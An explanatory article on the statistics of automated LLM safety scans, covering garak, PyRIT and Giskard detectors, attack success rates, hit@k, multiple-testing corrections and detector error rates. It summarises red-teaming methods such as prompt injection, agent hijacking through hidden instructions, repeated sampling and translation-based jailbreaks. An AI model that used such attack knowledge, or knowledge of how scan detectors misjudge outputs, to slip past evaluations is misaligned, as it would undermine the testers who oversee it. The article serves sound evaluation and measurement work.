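# False findings in large safety scans of language models: causes, statistical corrections and reporting

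## How a safety scan turns model outputs into a list of vulnerabilities

A safety scan is an automated test of a large language model, an AI system that answers written prompts with text. Software sends the model thousands of prompts designed to make it misbehave, for example by leaking private data, writing insults, inventing facts or following an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document. Other software marks the answers that look like failures. The scan then produces a report listing the model's apparent weaknesses, usually with a percentage beside each. The idea comes from red-teaming, a computer security practice in which staff attack their own organisation's systems to find weak points before an outsider does.

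Companies use these reports to compare models and to decide whether to deploy one. If a report contains false entries, an engineer may spend a week on a weakness that the model does not have, or may miss a real weakness in a list full of false ones. Some false entries are bound to appear because language models choose their words partly at random, the software that judges the answers makes mistakes, and one scan can contain hundreds of separate tests.

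### One probe, from prompt to verdict

The software that runs such a test is called a scanner. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compared four scanners and found that each has one component that supplies the attacking prompts and another that decides whether the attack worked. The first is a probe, a set of prompts designed to bring out one kind of failure. The second is a detector, which may be a simple rule, a trained classifier or another language model acting as judge. A probe and a detector that scores it form a probe-detector pair, the unit that a scan tests and reports.

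NVIDIA publishes garak, the Generative AI Red-teaming & Assessment Kit, a widely used free scanner. Version 0.18.0 has more than 190 probes. They cover jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules), prompt injection (instructions that an attacker inserts into text the model processes), data leakage, toxic language and other problems. Unless the user selects specific probes, garak runs all but a few.

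A run starts when the probe sends its prompts to the model, which by default answers each prompt five times. These repeated answers are called generations. They are needed because model output is often random and a single try reveals little, according to garak's *FAQ*. Some probes can adjust how many prompts they use, and garak's configuration guide sets a soft cap of 256 for these probes. At five generations each, 256 prompts produce 1,280 outputs for one probe. NVIDIA's *Configuration Schema*, which describes the version of garak inside the company's own platform, keeps the default of five and recommends raising it for statistical confidence.

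A detector then scores every output from 0.0 (no sign of the failure) to 1.0 (a clear case). *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) classifies 82% of the detectors in garak 0.13.2 as rule-based, meaning that they look for words or patterns in the text. The other 18% use a model. According to garak's *Scan evaluation*, an output counts as a hit if its score is at or above a threshold, which is 0.5 by default. A hit may be a real failure or a harmless answer that the detector misclassified.

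The share of outputs that are hits is the attack success rate, or ASR. Erez and colleagues write it as

ASR = (1/N) × Σ E(xᵢ, M(xᵢ))

where xᵢ is the i-th attack prompt, M(xᵢ) is the model's answer to it, N is the number of attempts, and E is the detector, which returns 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise. E is part of the formula, so the ASR measures the model and the detector together, and a different detector can produce a different ASR from the same answers.

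garak's *Reading the results* follows a small example to the end. The target is GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and the probe tries to make it swear. The run dates from 2023, but the order of events still holds. GPT-2 produced 20 outputs, and several keyword detectors read the same 20. The one that looks for insulting references to animals found nothing, and its row in the report reads PASS, 20 of 20 outputs OK. Another, for slurs about mental disability, marked three outputs, so its row reads FAIL, 17 of 20 OK, with a failure rate of 15%. One batch of text thus yielded a clean result and an apparent vulnerability.

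A row is marked FAIL if it has even one hit. A row with one hit in a thousand outputs therefore gets the same label as a row with nine hundred, and only the rate shown beside the label differs.

The number of rows depends on which detectors garak is set to use. Each probe names a primary detector and may also name "extended" ones. For instance, one probe uses pleading prompts to try to get a Windows 10 product key from the model. Its primary detector checks for product keys, and the probe also lists one optional extended detector. By default, garak uses only the primary detector, which gives roughly one row per active probe. Switching on the extended detectors produces more rows from the same outputs, and more chances of a FAIL.

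garak's *Reporting* describes what else a row can hold. From 30 outputs upwards it has a 95% confidence interval around the ASR, which garak computes by bootstrap: the program redraws the results at random 10,000 times and looks at how much the rate moves. If someone has measured the detector's error rates, the interval allows for them. If nobody has, the calculation assumes a perfect detector. Each row also carries a figure called hit@k, the chance that at least one of k answers to a prompt is a hit. Its purpose is to reflect a patient attacker, since a jailbreak that works one time in five has an ASR of only 20% and yet succeeds sooner or later. The same arithmetic magnifies detector mistakes, though. A detector that wrongly marks 2% of harmless outputs will, if its mistakes are independent, wrongly mark at least one of five answers for nearly 10% of prompts.

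garak's developers do not oversell these numbers. To the question whether the results have scientific validity, the garak FAQ answers "No", and explains that scores from different probes share no common scale. A 15% failure rate on one probe may be worse news than 40% on another.

### How PyRIT and Giskard differ

Microsoft's scanner, PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool), runs scenarios, which bundle attack strategies, datasets and scoring, according to Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner*. Microsoft provides a success rate for each scenario. According to Song's *Scoring Scorers* (2026), the first versions scored answers by matching strings, for example treating the word "Sorry" as a sign of refusal, and the team later switched to language models as judges. A PyRIT judge either decides whether the attack reached its objective, true or false, or grades the harm in an answer, usually on a scale from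 1 to 5. In a multi-turn attack, a "True" ends the conversation immediately, so the judge's verdicts also determine how much text there is to judge.

To run a scan with Giskard, a company that makes testing tools for AI systems, the user describes in a sentence or two what the system is for and what it must refuse. Seven generators then supply test conversations, some newly created and some from fixed datasets (Giskard's *Scan API* lists all seven). A language model reads each finished conversation and decides whether it passes or fails, without any string matching (Giskard's *How the Scan Works*). Runs with different random seeds contain different tests, so their pass rates are not comparable. Giskard tells users to review the failing conversations because the judging model can be wrong.

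These differences affect which corrections a reviewer can apply, but the basic data are much the same in all three programs. Fallible judges give many yes-or-no verdicts on answers that would differ if the model were run again.

### Where false findings come in

A finding is a probe-detector pair that the scan reports as a vulnerability. It can be false because the detector made an error, as when a keyword detector flags a refusal that repeats the forbidden word. It can also be false by chance, because the model's answers vary each time it is asked and one batch may contain more hits than the next. Testing many pairs makes false findings more likely, since a chance result that would be rare for a single pair is likely to occur at least once among several hundred.

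In a real scan, nobody knows which findings are false, so it is hard to see what a correction achieves. The running example below is therefore an invented scan, in which we chose where the weaknesses are. None of its numbers come from a real model or detector.

| The invented scan | |
|---|---|
| Probe-detector pairs | 300, in 30 families of ten |
| Outputs per pair | 200 (40 prompts, 5 generations each) |
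| Pairs with a real weakness | 30, all within five families |
| Real failure rate in those 30 pairs | 5% of outputs |
| Real failure rate in the other 270 pairs | zero |
| Detector false-positive rate | 2% of harmless outputs marked as hits |
| Detector sensitivity | 90% of real failures marked as hits |

A family is a group of related pairs, such as ten variations on prompt injection. The five families that contain weaknesses have 50 pairs in total, 20 of which are sound.

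In a sound pair, all 200 outputs are harmless, and the detector wrongly marks about 2% of them, or four, as failures. A weak pair has on average ten real failures, of which the detector catches nine, and 190 harmless outputs, of which it wrongly marks 3.8. That makes an average of 12.8 hits, or an ASR of 6.4%. The scan has to distinguish pairs that average four hits from pairs that average about thirteen, even though the hit count for each pair varies from run to run.

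garak's rule that one hit means FAIL would be useless here. The chance that a sound pair gets through 200 outputs without a single false hit is 0.98 to the power 200, or 1.8%. About 265 of the 270 sound pairs would fail. Collecting more data makes matters worse: with 20 outputs per pair, a third of the sound pairs would fail, and with 200 nearly all of them do. The rule makes sense for a detector that almost never errs, such as one that searches for an exact secret string. For any other detector the scan needs a test that asks whether there are more hits than the detector's own mistakes would explain.

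### The statistical terms

Such a test begins with a null hypothesis, a testable statement that there is nothing to report for a pair. For the invented scan, the null hypothesis can be that the model never really fails on this probe, so each output has a 2% chance of being a hit.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one in hand if the null hypothesis is true. Seven hits or more in 200 outputs would happen to a sound pair 10.9% of the time, so seven hits have a p-value of 0.109. For eight hits it is 0.049, and for thirteen, a typical count for a weak pair, about 0.0002. Testing "at 5%" means reporting every pair with a p-value of 0.05 or less, which here comes to eight hits or more. (These figures treat the 200 outputs as independent. Five answers to the same prompt usually resemble one another, so the real position is somewhat worse.)

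The chance that a finding is false can be much higher than its p-value. In the invented scan, a pair with exactly eight hits has a p-value of 0.049, but about 85% of such pairs are false findings. The scan has nine times as many sound pairs as weak ones, and on average about eight sound pairs will show exactly eight hits, compared with one or two weak pairs.

Power is the probability that a test detects a real weakness of a given size. Under the eight-hit rule, a pair with a true failure rate of 5% has about a 95% chance of being listed as a vulnerability. That chance would be lower with a smaller failure rate or a stricter rule. Every correction for false findings reduces power in some way.

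Suppose the model is sound on all 300 pairs, so that every null hypothesis is true, and each test has exactly a 5% chance of a false alarm. The scan will still report an average of 15 vulnerabilities (5% of 300), whether or not the tests are independent. If they are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95³⁰⁰, or 0.9999998. Confidence intervals have the same problem, since about 15 of 300 intervals at the 95% level will miss the true value even when each is correctly constructed.

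Statisticians measure the error of a whole set of tests in two main ways. Both count false discoveries, which are findings whose null hypothesis is true. The family-wise error rate, or FWER, is the probability of at least one false discovery in the set. ("Family" here means the whole set of tests, all 300 pairs, not the families of ten.) The false discovery rate, or FDR, is the expected share of findings that are false discoveries, with the share counted as zero when there are no findings. A reviewer who holds the FWER at 5% wants 19 scans out of 20 to give a list with no false entries. A reviewer who holds the FDR at 5% accepts that about one entry in 20 may be false, on average over many scans, and gets more power in exchange.

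Testing the invented scan at 5% with no correction identifies about 28 of the 30 real weaknesses but also wrongly flags about 13 sound pairs. The chance of at least one false finding (the FWER) is practically 100%, and the expected share of false findings in the list (the FDR) is about 32%.

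## Deciding what counts as a vulnerability before testing

Saying that a model is vulnerable to prompt injection can mean that it followed an injected instruction at least once during the scan, that it follows such instructions more often than the company is willing to accept, or that it follows them more often than a rival model or its own previous version does. Each claim has a different null hypothesis and needs a different kind of evidence.

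| Claim | Null hypothesis | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: the model produced this failure at least once | None of the outputs is a real failure | Reading the outputs that the detector marked |
| Rate: the model fails more often than a stated tolerance | The true failure rate is at or below the tolerance | An exact binomial test |
| Comparison: the model fails more often than another model or an earlier version | The model fails no more often than the other one | A paired test on the same prompts |

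Whoever runs the scan has to decide what counts as a vulnerability before seeing the results, because a reviewer who decides afterwards can make almost any row of the results look like a finding.

### One real failure

An existence claim concerns something that has already happened. If the model printed a customer's real phone number, luck in the sampling cannot make that untrue. A model with a failure rate of exactly zero would never produce a failure, so a single real one refutes the null hypothesis, however many other pairs the scan tested. The only possible mistake is to take a harmless output for a failure. Detectors do this regularly, so a person has to read the marked output and, in this example, check that the number belongs to a customer.

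A hit on its own may be very weak evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of it by 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the testing procedure gives a false positive. For one output and a detector that wrongly marks 2% of harmless text, that factor is 50. But a scan checks many outputs. In the invented scan, about 98% of sound pairs have at least one false hit, so finding "at least one hit" multiplies the odds by at most 1.02. The detector marks 1,464 outputs in that scan on average, and only 270 of them are real failures.

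The reader also needs a written definition of the failure, because a prompt written to test for forbidden content may ask for something that is allowed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) examined ten prompts that Chu and colleagues had used to test for forbidden political content. It found that answering one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A scanner that counts every answer to such prompts as a failure will report false findings, even if its detector recognises answers perfectly.

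A row with no failures does not prove that the model cannot fail. A model that fails once in a thousand outputs has a 59% chance of producing no failures on 520 prompts. Zero failures in 520 prompts let Kaur conclude only that the failure rate on prompts of that kind is at most 0.57%, with 95% confidence.

### When one success is enough

Security engineers have good reason to care about existence claims, because attackers can try again. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured the effect of repeated attempts on an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes attacks that hid malicious instructions in the data the agent was working on. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25 attempts at each attack. The model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet,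 is now old, but the effect applies to any model whose answers vary.

The hit@k figure in garak's reports measures this effect. To calculate it, garak follows a formula that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021 for models that write code. In its standard form, for a prompt with n scored answers of which c are hits, it is

hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the n contain no hit. garak then averages the result over all prompts.

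Suppose five prompts get five answers each, and every prompt has exactly one hit. The ASR and hit@1 are both 20% (5 out of 25), while hit@2 is 40% (1 − 6/10) and hit@5 is 100%. If one prompt instead has five hits and the other four have none, the ASR is still 20%, but hit@5 is also only 20%. An attacker who keeps retrying will eventually succeed with every prompt in the first case, but gains nothing in the second by repeating a prompt that failed at first.

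By default, garak reports hit@k for k = 1 and for k equal to the number of generations. In the second case, the formula only records whether a prompt had any hit. A scan with five generations cannot estimate hit@25, and extrapolating is risky. Figures quoted in Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, show why. A single attempt against OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every attempt had that same chance, independently of the others, at least one of fifteen attempts would succeed 38% of the time, but the reported figure was 20.0%. Some attacks evidently work much more often than others, so repetition helps less than a calculation assuming equal chances predicts.

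### When a finding should be a pattern

Eliciting one failure from a model gives little evidence of what else will go wrong. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, which introduces the DISCO discovery method, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish failure cases (individual examples) from failure modes (predictable relationships between kinds of input and kinds of output). They argue that examples do not establish a pattern and that a pattern may be easier to fix than isolated cases. Their null hypotheses therefore include tolerances, such as that a model does something "at most 20% of the time".

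*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) assigns two incidents to different failure modes if preventing one would leave the other uncaught. Ten variations on prompt injection that a single fix would stop therefore count as one mode, even if the scanner lists ten failures.

Whether to look for cases or modes depends on the decision to be made. One leaked password is reason enough to change the password and close the leak, however rare such leaks are. A single successful attack also makes a good regression test, which checks that an old fault has not come back. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a routine in which testers sort the successful attacks and turn a subset into reproducible test cases. A rate is needed to decide whether to retrain a model or tell customers that it is prone to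 rudeness, since one rude answer in 1,280 outputs would justify neither the cost of retraining nor the claim.

A sensible plan, written in advance, names the few failures for which one verified case is a finding, such as leaking a credential or running a malicious program. It sets a tolerance for everything else, which includes most rows in a large scan.

### Testing a rate against a tolerance

The exact binomial test gives the probability of seeing at least k failures in n outputs if the true rate is exactly the tolerance, p₀:

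p-value = Σ C(n, i) × p₀ⁱ × (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

"Exact" means the calculation uses the binomial distribution itself rather than a bell-curve approximation, which is poor when failures are rare. A true rate below the tolerance would make k failures even less likely, so the calculation covers every rate the null hypothesis allows.

Suppose a company tolerates insults in 5% of answers to hostile prompts. It sends 40 prompts, gets one answer to each, and a person who reads them all finds five insults. A model at the 5% limit would produce two on average, and five or more with a probability of 0.048, so the company can report at the 5% significance level that the rate exceeds its tolerance. With four insults, the observed rate would be 10%, twice the tolerance, but the p-value would be 0.138. That result would not show that the model is within the limit, because 40 answers are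 too few to tell an unlucky run from a rate that is too high.

If nobody reads the answers, the calculation has to allow for the detector, because the tolerance applies to real failures and the scan counts hits. The expected hit rate at the limit is

sensitivity × tolerance + false-positive rate × (1 − tolerance)

The eight-hit rule in the invented scan corresponds to a tolerance of zero. With a tolerance of 1%, the expected hit rate rises from 2% to 2.88% (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99), and a pair needs 11 hits to be reported at the 5% level. The power to detect a weakness with a 5% failure rate falls from 95% to 74%.

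A p-value limits the chance of a false alarm only if testers choose the tolerance before they see the results. A pair with nine hits, for example, has a p-value of 0.020 with zero tolerance and 0.126 with a tolerance of 1%. Someone who has already seen the nine hits could pick whichever tolerance gives the answer they want.

The tolerance also needs a unit, such as prompts or responses. Kaur discusses a test in the published documentation for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, which drew five responses to each of 328 prompts. The document reports harmful behaviour for four prompts, a rate per prompt of 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. It does not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so the rate per response cannot be calculated. "At most 1% of prompts" and "at most 1% of responses" are different null hypotheses, and a model may satisfy only one of them. The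 binomial test also requires independent outcomes, and five responses to the same prompt are generally not independent.

### Testing whether a new version is worse

To compare two versions of a model, a tester can run both on the same prompts and look only at the prompts where their results differ. Prompts on which both fail or both succeed don't indicate which version is worse. If the versions are equally likely to fail, then when only one fails, it is as likely to be the new version as the old. The number of prompts on which only the new version fails then behaves like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses.

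This is the exact one-sided form of McNemar's test. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend it in *When LLMs get significantly worse* for checking whether compressing a model has reduced its accuracy. The arithmetic is the same for safety failures.

Suppose the old version fails on 12 of 200 prompts and the new one on 20, with one answer per prompt. If both fail on the same ten prompts, then ten prompts trip only the new version and two trip only the old. The chance of ten or more heads in 12 fair coin tosses is 79/4,096, or 0.019, so the new version looks worse. But if the two versions share only four failures, 16 prompts trip only the new version and eight trip only the old, and the p-value is 0.076. The totals are 12 and 20 in both cases, so a reviewer who has only the two attack success rates cannot carry out this test.

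Ignoring the pairing usually wastes information. For a typical compressed model, Kübler and colleagues calculated that treating the two sets of results as independent overstates the uncertainty of the difference by a factor of about 2.2. With the paired test and 25,282 test items, they detected a 0.79-percentage-point drop in accuracy in one compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, with a p-value of 0.000017. Anyone following the rule of thumb of dismissing differences below 2% would have missed it.

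In a second run of the unchanged model, 1.3% of the items changed from right to wrong or the reverse. At that rate, about 40 results would change in a scan of 3,000 prompts even if the model stayed the same. A single prompt that used to pass and now fails therefore shows that the new version can fail on that prompt, but it is not evidence that the new version is worse.

With five generations per prompt, each prompt's result is a share, such as two failures in five, so McNemar's test no longer fits directly. Kübler and colleagues use a permutation test for scores of this kind. The test repeatedly swaps the two versions' scores at random within each prompt and counts how often the resulting difference is at least as large as the observed one.

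Comparisons still need a lot of data. According to Kaur, 299 prompts without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 0.5% and 1%, a test needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. That figure assumes independent results, and pairing usually reduces it.

### When attack success rates are comparable

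A small p-value shows that two numbers differ by more than chance would explain, but not that they measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying probability, and set two conditions for comparing ASRs. It must make sense to compare the underlying probabilities, which they call conceptual coherence, and each ASR must be a valid measurement of its own probability.

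Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a comparison of two jailbreaking methods by Huang and colleagues, who reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival on the same model. Huang and colleagues collected 392 answers to each prompt for their own method and used another model to pick the most promising, but the rival method got one answer per prompt. A prompt that works once in a hundred tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392, so much of the gap could come from the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

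They then tested how well repetition alone works. They took 160 supposedly harmful prompts from the study by Chu and colleagues, sent them to Llama 2 7B Chat without a jailbreak, and sampled 50 answers to each with high randomness. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the prompts. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for the same prompts with one answer each, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks. The studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but repeated sampling is clearly a strong alternative to elaborate jailbreaks.

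Some comparisons are valid even when the models faced different numbers of attempts. In the figures that Schneier quotes, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases within fifteen attempts, and against GPT 5.6 Sol in 3.1% of cases with one attempt. Extra attempts give attackers more chances to succeed, so the imbalance favored GPT 5.6 Sol, and the conclusion that Opus 5 did better still holds.

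The detector can violate the second condition even when the prompts and the number of attempts match. In an example constructed by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail on 50% of prompts, and the detector is right about 80% of each system's outputs. But it overcounts failures for one system and undercounts them for the other, so the expected attack success rates are 60% and 46%. With enough prompts, McNemar's test would almost certainly find this difference significant, even though the systems fail equally often.

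### Scores relative to other models

garak has its own form of comparison, the Z-score, which places the target among a reference set of models. garak's *Calibration* describes the set as a "bag" of recent models in three size classes, with no more than two from any provider and a preference for models whose weights are public. For each probe-detector pair, garak works out the mean pass rate in the bag (the pass rate is one minus the ASR) and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the models are spread. Then

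Z = (target's pass rate − mean pass rate) / standard deviation

A score of zero is average, and a negative score is worse than average. Roughly two-thirds of models score between −1 and +1 on any pair.

A low Z-score means that the target did worse on this pair than most models in the bag, not that it fails often. If the bag averages a 99% pass rate with a standard deviation of two percentage points, a target that passes 95% of the time scores −2, which garak classes as much worse than average. If the bag averages 30% with a standard deviation of ten points, a target that passes 45% of the time scores +1.5 and still fails on more than half its outputs. A tolerance of 10% failures, for example, would pass the first target and flag the second.

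The Z-score in garak divides a difference by the spread between models, which does not depend on how many outputs the target produced. A statistical test would instead divide the difference by its sampling error, and a result of −2 would be fairly strong evidence. A garak Z-score is therefore not a test result. A 95% pass rate measured on 200 independent outputs has a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points, so chance alone could easily move the score in the example above by three-quarters of a point either way.

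The scoring method also makes low scores common. If pass rates follow a bell curve, about 16% of models score below −1 on any pair. An ordinary model scanned on 300 pairs would have about 48 such scores just from the usual variation between models. Pass rates close to 100% often do not follow a bell curve, and garak calculates a Shapiro-Wilk p-value to check how well they fit one.

garak converts the scores into grades from 1 to 5, and the bottom 15% of models get the worst relative grade. When it combines grades, it takes the lowest, so that a serious weakness does not disappear in an average. The price is more false alarms. If the grades in a group of ten pairs were independent, an ordinary model would have an 80% chance of at least one worst grade among them.

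## Measuring how often the detectors are wrong

The tests in the invented scan all assume that the detector wrongly marks 2% of harmless outputs. In a real scan, someone has to measure that rate first, because the other calculations depend on it. The eight-hit rule reports about 13 sound pairs as vulnerabilities, compared with about 265 if a single hit were enough, but the threshold of eight was calculated from the 2% rate. If the detector actually marks 4% of harmless outputs, a sound pair averages eight hits, and the rule reports more than half of the sound pairs.

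### How accurate garak's detectors are

In an early measurement published in 2024, Brokman and colleagues labelled more than 1,000 responses by hand and compared their labels with the verdicts of the four scanners. garak's margin of error reached 26%, which they equate with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. PyRIT, which used language models as judges, had the smallest errors.

Some of the same researchers worked on a larger study of garak 0.13.2. Erez and colleagues ran 25 attack categories against Mistral-Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini, three times each, and collected about 23,000 responses. They reduced the randomness in the models' word choice as far as possible, then scored every response twice, once with garak's default detectors and once with the language model Grok-4.1 as a general-purpose judge. Both methods scored the same text, so any difference in the results came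 from the scoring.

The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six of them. The disagreement rate ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in the Misleading category.

Disagreement does not reveal which verdict is right. For the 22 categories, Erez and colleagues therefore had a third model, GPT-5.2, judge the responses without seeing the earlier verdicts, and they treated its answers as correct. By that standard the default detectors were right 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 was right 89% of the time. The averages hide very large differences between categories:

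| Attack category | Default detector accuracy | Grok-4.1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading (false claims) | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen (malicious code) | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Divergence | 37.0% | 100.0% |
| Topic (controversial subjects) | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| Encoding (encoded text) | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| Leak Replay (memorised text) | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Snowball | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| AV Spam Scanning (known test strings) | 100.0% | 97.8% |

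In the Misleading category, the default verdicts were wrong 98% of the time. But the default detectors were more accurate than the judge model, Grok-4.1, in four categories, including Leak Replay, so replacing all of them with a judge model is not the best policy. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% when Erez and colleagues had replaced 17 detectors, and fell slightly when they replaced the rest. Replacing them all added $5.25 to the cost of a scan.

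These accuracy figures depend on GPT-5.2's labels being right. To check them, the study's first author labelled 200 responses and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93%. In ten of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 labelled the attack successful and the human did not, mostly in the Encoding and ANSI Escape categories. The 200 responses are spread over 25 categories, and about eight per category is far too few to confirm any single row of the table. Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 are also both language models, and if they tend to misjudge the same responses, the 89% figure is too high.

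A detector's accuracy reflects two kinds of error, marking harmless outputs and missing real failures. Only the first kind creates false findings, so even a perfectly reliable accuracy figure would not be enough to set up a test.

### Repeated attempts against a weak detector

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested how a detector performs when a model answers the same request many times. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 100 times each, with no jailbreak and no change of wording. A request counted as a success if the scoring procedure marked at least one of its 100 answers as successful.

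With one answer per request, all three scoring methods found no successes. With 100 answers per request, a check for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, because every request had at least one answer that contained none of the listed phrases. A trained classifier gave 80%. The strictest method, in which the model Qwen3-30B graded whether an answer was specific and convincing, gave 50%. An informal manual reading gave about 42%.

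Part of the rise is real, since a model that refuses once may comply later. But if the manual reading is roughly right, the refusal-phrase check counted 29 of the 50 requests as successes even though none of their answers succeeded. Some of the answers it accepted were incoherent text that contained no refusal.

This kind of counting magnifies small error rates, as hit@k does. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a detector with a 1% false-positive rate and independent errors would wrongly count 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 attempts. With a 2% rate and 100 attempts, the figure would be 87%.

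The choice of detector also changed the ranking of attacks. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic had the highest success rate of eight attacks according to the refusal-phrase check (96.0%) and the lowest according to Qwen3-30B (2.7%). Of 50 answers from one model that were read manually, 31 simply translated the request back into English. No detector was always the strictest. For an attack that uses fictional scenarios, the classifier found no successes in 150 cases and Qwen3-30B found 56. Nobody has checked Qwen3-30B against independent human labels in this setting, so its 50% estimate may be too high or too low.

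### False-positive rates in published tests

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six detectors with human labels on two sets of responses to jailbreaks. The best detector, JADES, which splits each harmful request into smaller questions, wrongly marked 5.8% of failed attacks as successful in one set and 3.9% in the other. The 2% in the invented scan is therefore optimistic for a detector that judges whether a jailbreak worked.

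The second set also shows why a good accuracy figure can mislead. Only 73 of its 330 answers are successful attacks, so a detector that never marked anything would be 78% accurate. The judge from JailbreakBench, a widely used benchmark, was right on 85.5% of the answers, but more than a third of those it marked as successful attacks were not. Its false-positive rate, calculated from Mu's figures, was about 12%.

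*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, reports much larger errors. Its automated judge, a combination of language models, marked 37.9% of harmless responses as violations and missed 16.4% of real ones. MLCommons had tuned the judge to miss few violations, which tends to produce more false alarms. It also notes that responses to jailbreaks are harder to judge than responses to plain prompts, for both people and models. MLCommons decided not to publish each system's results by type of hazard, partly because it could not state a margin of error that accounted for the judge's mistakes.

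### What garak's detector scores contain

garak has its own quality figures for some detectors. According to garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, its developers run a detector on responses that people or language models have already labelled, and calculate three main scores. Precision is the share of the detector's hits that are real failures. Recall is the share of real failures that it marks, which is the same as sensitivity. F1 combines the two:

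F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

garak ranks detectors by F1 and calls anything above 0.8 "Excellent". With at least 50 labelled samples it adds a confidence interval for the score.

F1 cannot give a false-positive rate, because the formula omits the harmless answers that the detector correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 real failures and wrongly flags ten harmless answers. Its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.9, however many harmless answers the labelled set contains. But its false-positive rate is 2% if the set contains 500 harmless answers and 20% if it contains 50.

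Testers can calculate a detector's false-positive rate from the "pass_recall" field in the same file. This field gives the detector's specificity, the share of harmless responses that it correctly passes, and the false-positive rate is one minus that share. The sample entry in garak's documentation has an F1 of 0.85 and a pass_recall of 0.75. A real detector with those scores would rank as excellent but would wrongly flag a quarter of harmless responses, or 50 of the 200 outputs in a sound pair.

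Many scans will lack even this figure, because garak's developers have not evaluated every detector. Without it, garak calculates confidence intervals as if the detector were perfect. For a sound pair with four false hits in 200 outputs, the bootstrap interval runs from 0.5% to 4.0%, which appears to rule out a failure rate of zero even though the true rate is zero. The interval describes only how much the hit rate would vary if the scan were repeated, and that rate can be steady even if every hit is a mistake.

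### Labelling a sample by hand

The most direct remedy is for people to read some of the outputs and decide which are real failures, but how they choose those outputs matters a great deal.

The invented scan has 60,000 outputs, of which 300 are real failures. A random sample of 200 would contain about 199 harmless outputs, and the detector would mark four of them as hits. That gives a false-positive rate of 2%, with a 95% interval from 0.6% to 5.1%. The sample would contain about one real failure, so it would give almost no information about sensitivity. To measure sensitivity, the tester has to collect real failures elsewhere, for instance from a weaker model that fails on the same probes.

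When failures are rare, reading hits is a more efficient way to estimate the false-positive rate. Suppose a person reads 200 of the invented scan's roughly 1,464 hits, chosen at random, and finds 163 harmless. That suggests about 1,193 false hits in all. Nearly all the 60,000 outputs are harmless, so dividing by 60,000 gives a rate of 2.0%, with an interval of roughly 1.8% to 2.2%. This estimate is several times more precise than the earlier one for the same amount of work. The method fails if the model misbehaves often, because the number of harmless outputs is then unknown.

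The labels themselves need care. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, nine reviewers labelled the same 40 responses and reached a reliability of 0.88 on the final verdict, after which a single person labelled each of the remaining responses in a set of 859. An overlap like this at least shows how far people agree before one person's opinion becomes the standard. The labeller should not see the detector's verdict first, because it pulls the human answer towards it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of invented product titles, acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict.

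Each detector also needs its own measurement, ideally for each type of probe. Suppose the average false-positive rate in the invented scan is 2%, but half of the sound pairs have a rate of 1% and the other half have a rate of 3%. The eight-hit rule then produces about 34 false findings, almost all from the pairs at 3%, compared with 13 if every pair had a rate of 2%.

### Control scans

A control scan runs the detectors on material known to be safe, so every hit is a mistake and nobody has to label anything. One way is to keep a probe's format but replace its harmful request with a harmless one. For example, a probe that hides a request for malware inside a role-play can hide a request for a bread recipe instead. The model under test answers as usual, and the detector scores the answers.

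Another way is to run the detector on answers that people have already judged safe. These should include awkward cases, such as refusals that repeat the forbidden words, safe advice without an explicit refusal, and garbled text.

Stored answers are the only sensible choice for testing a detector that looks for missing refusals. If the test used harmless questions, which a model ought to answer, the detector would mark nearly every helpful reply as a failure. Those errors wouldn't show how it handles harmless answers to harmful requests.

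A small control gives a rough estimate of the false-positive rate. If a detector flags none of 149 safe answers, the tester can rule out a rate of 2% or more with 95% confidence. If it flags three of 150, the estimate is 2%, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 5.7%. A harmless-prompt control can be as large as the main scan, since it requires only more computing time.

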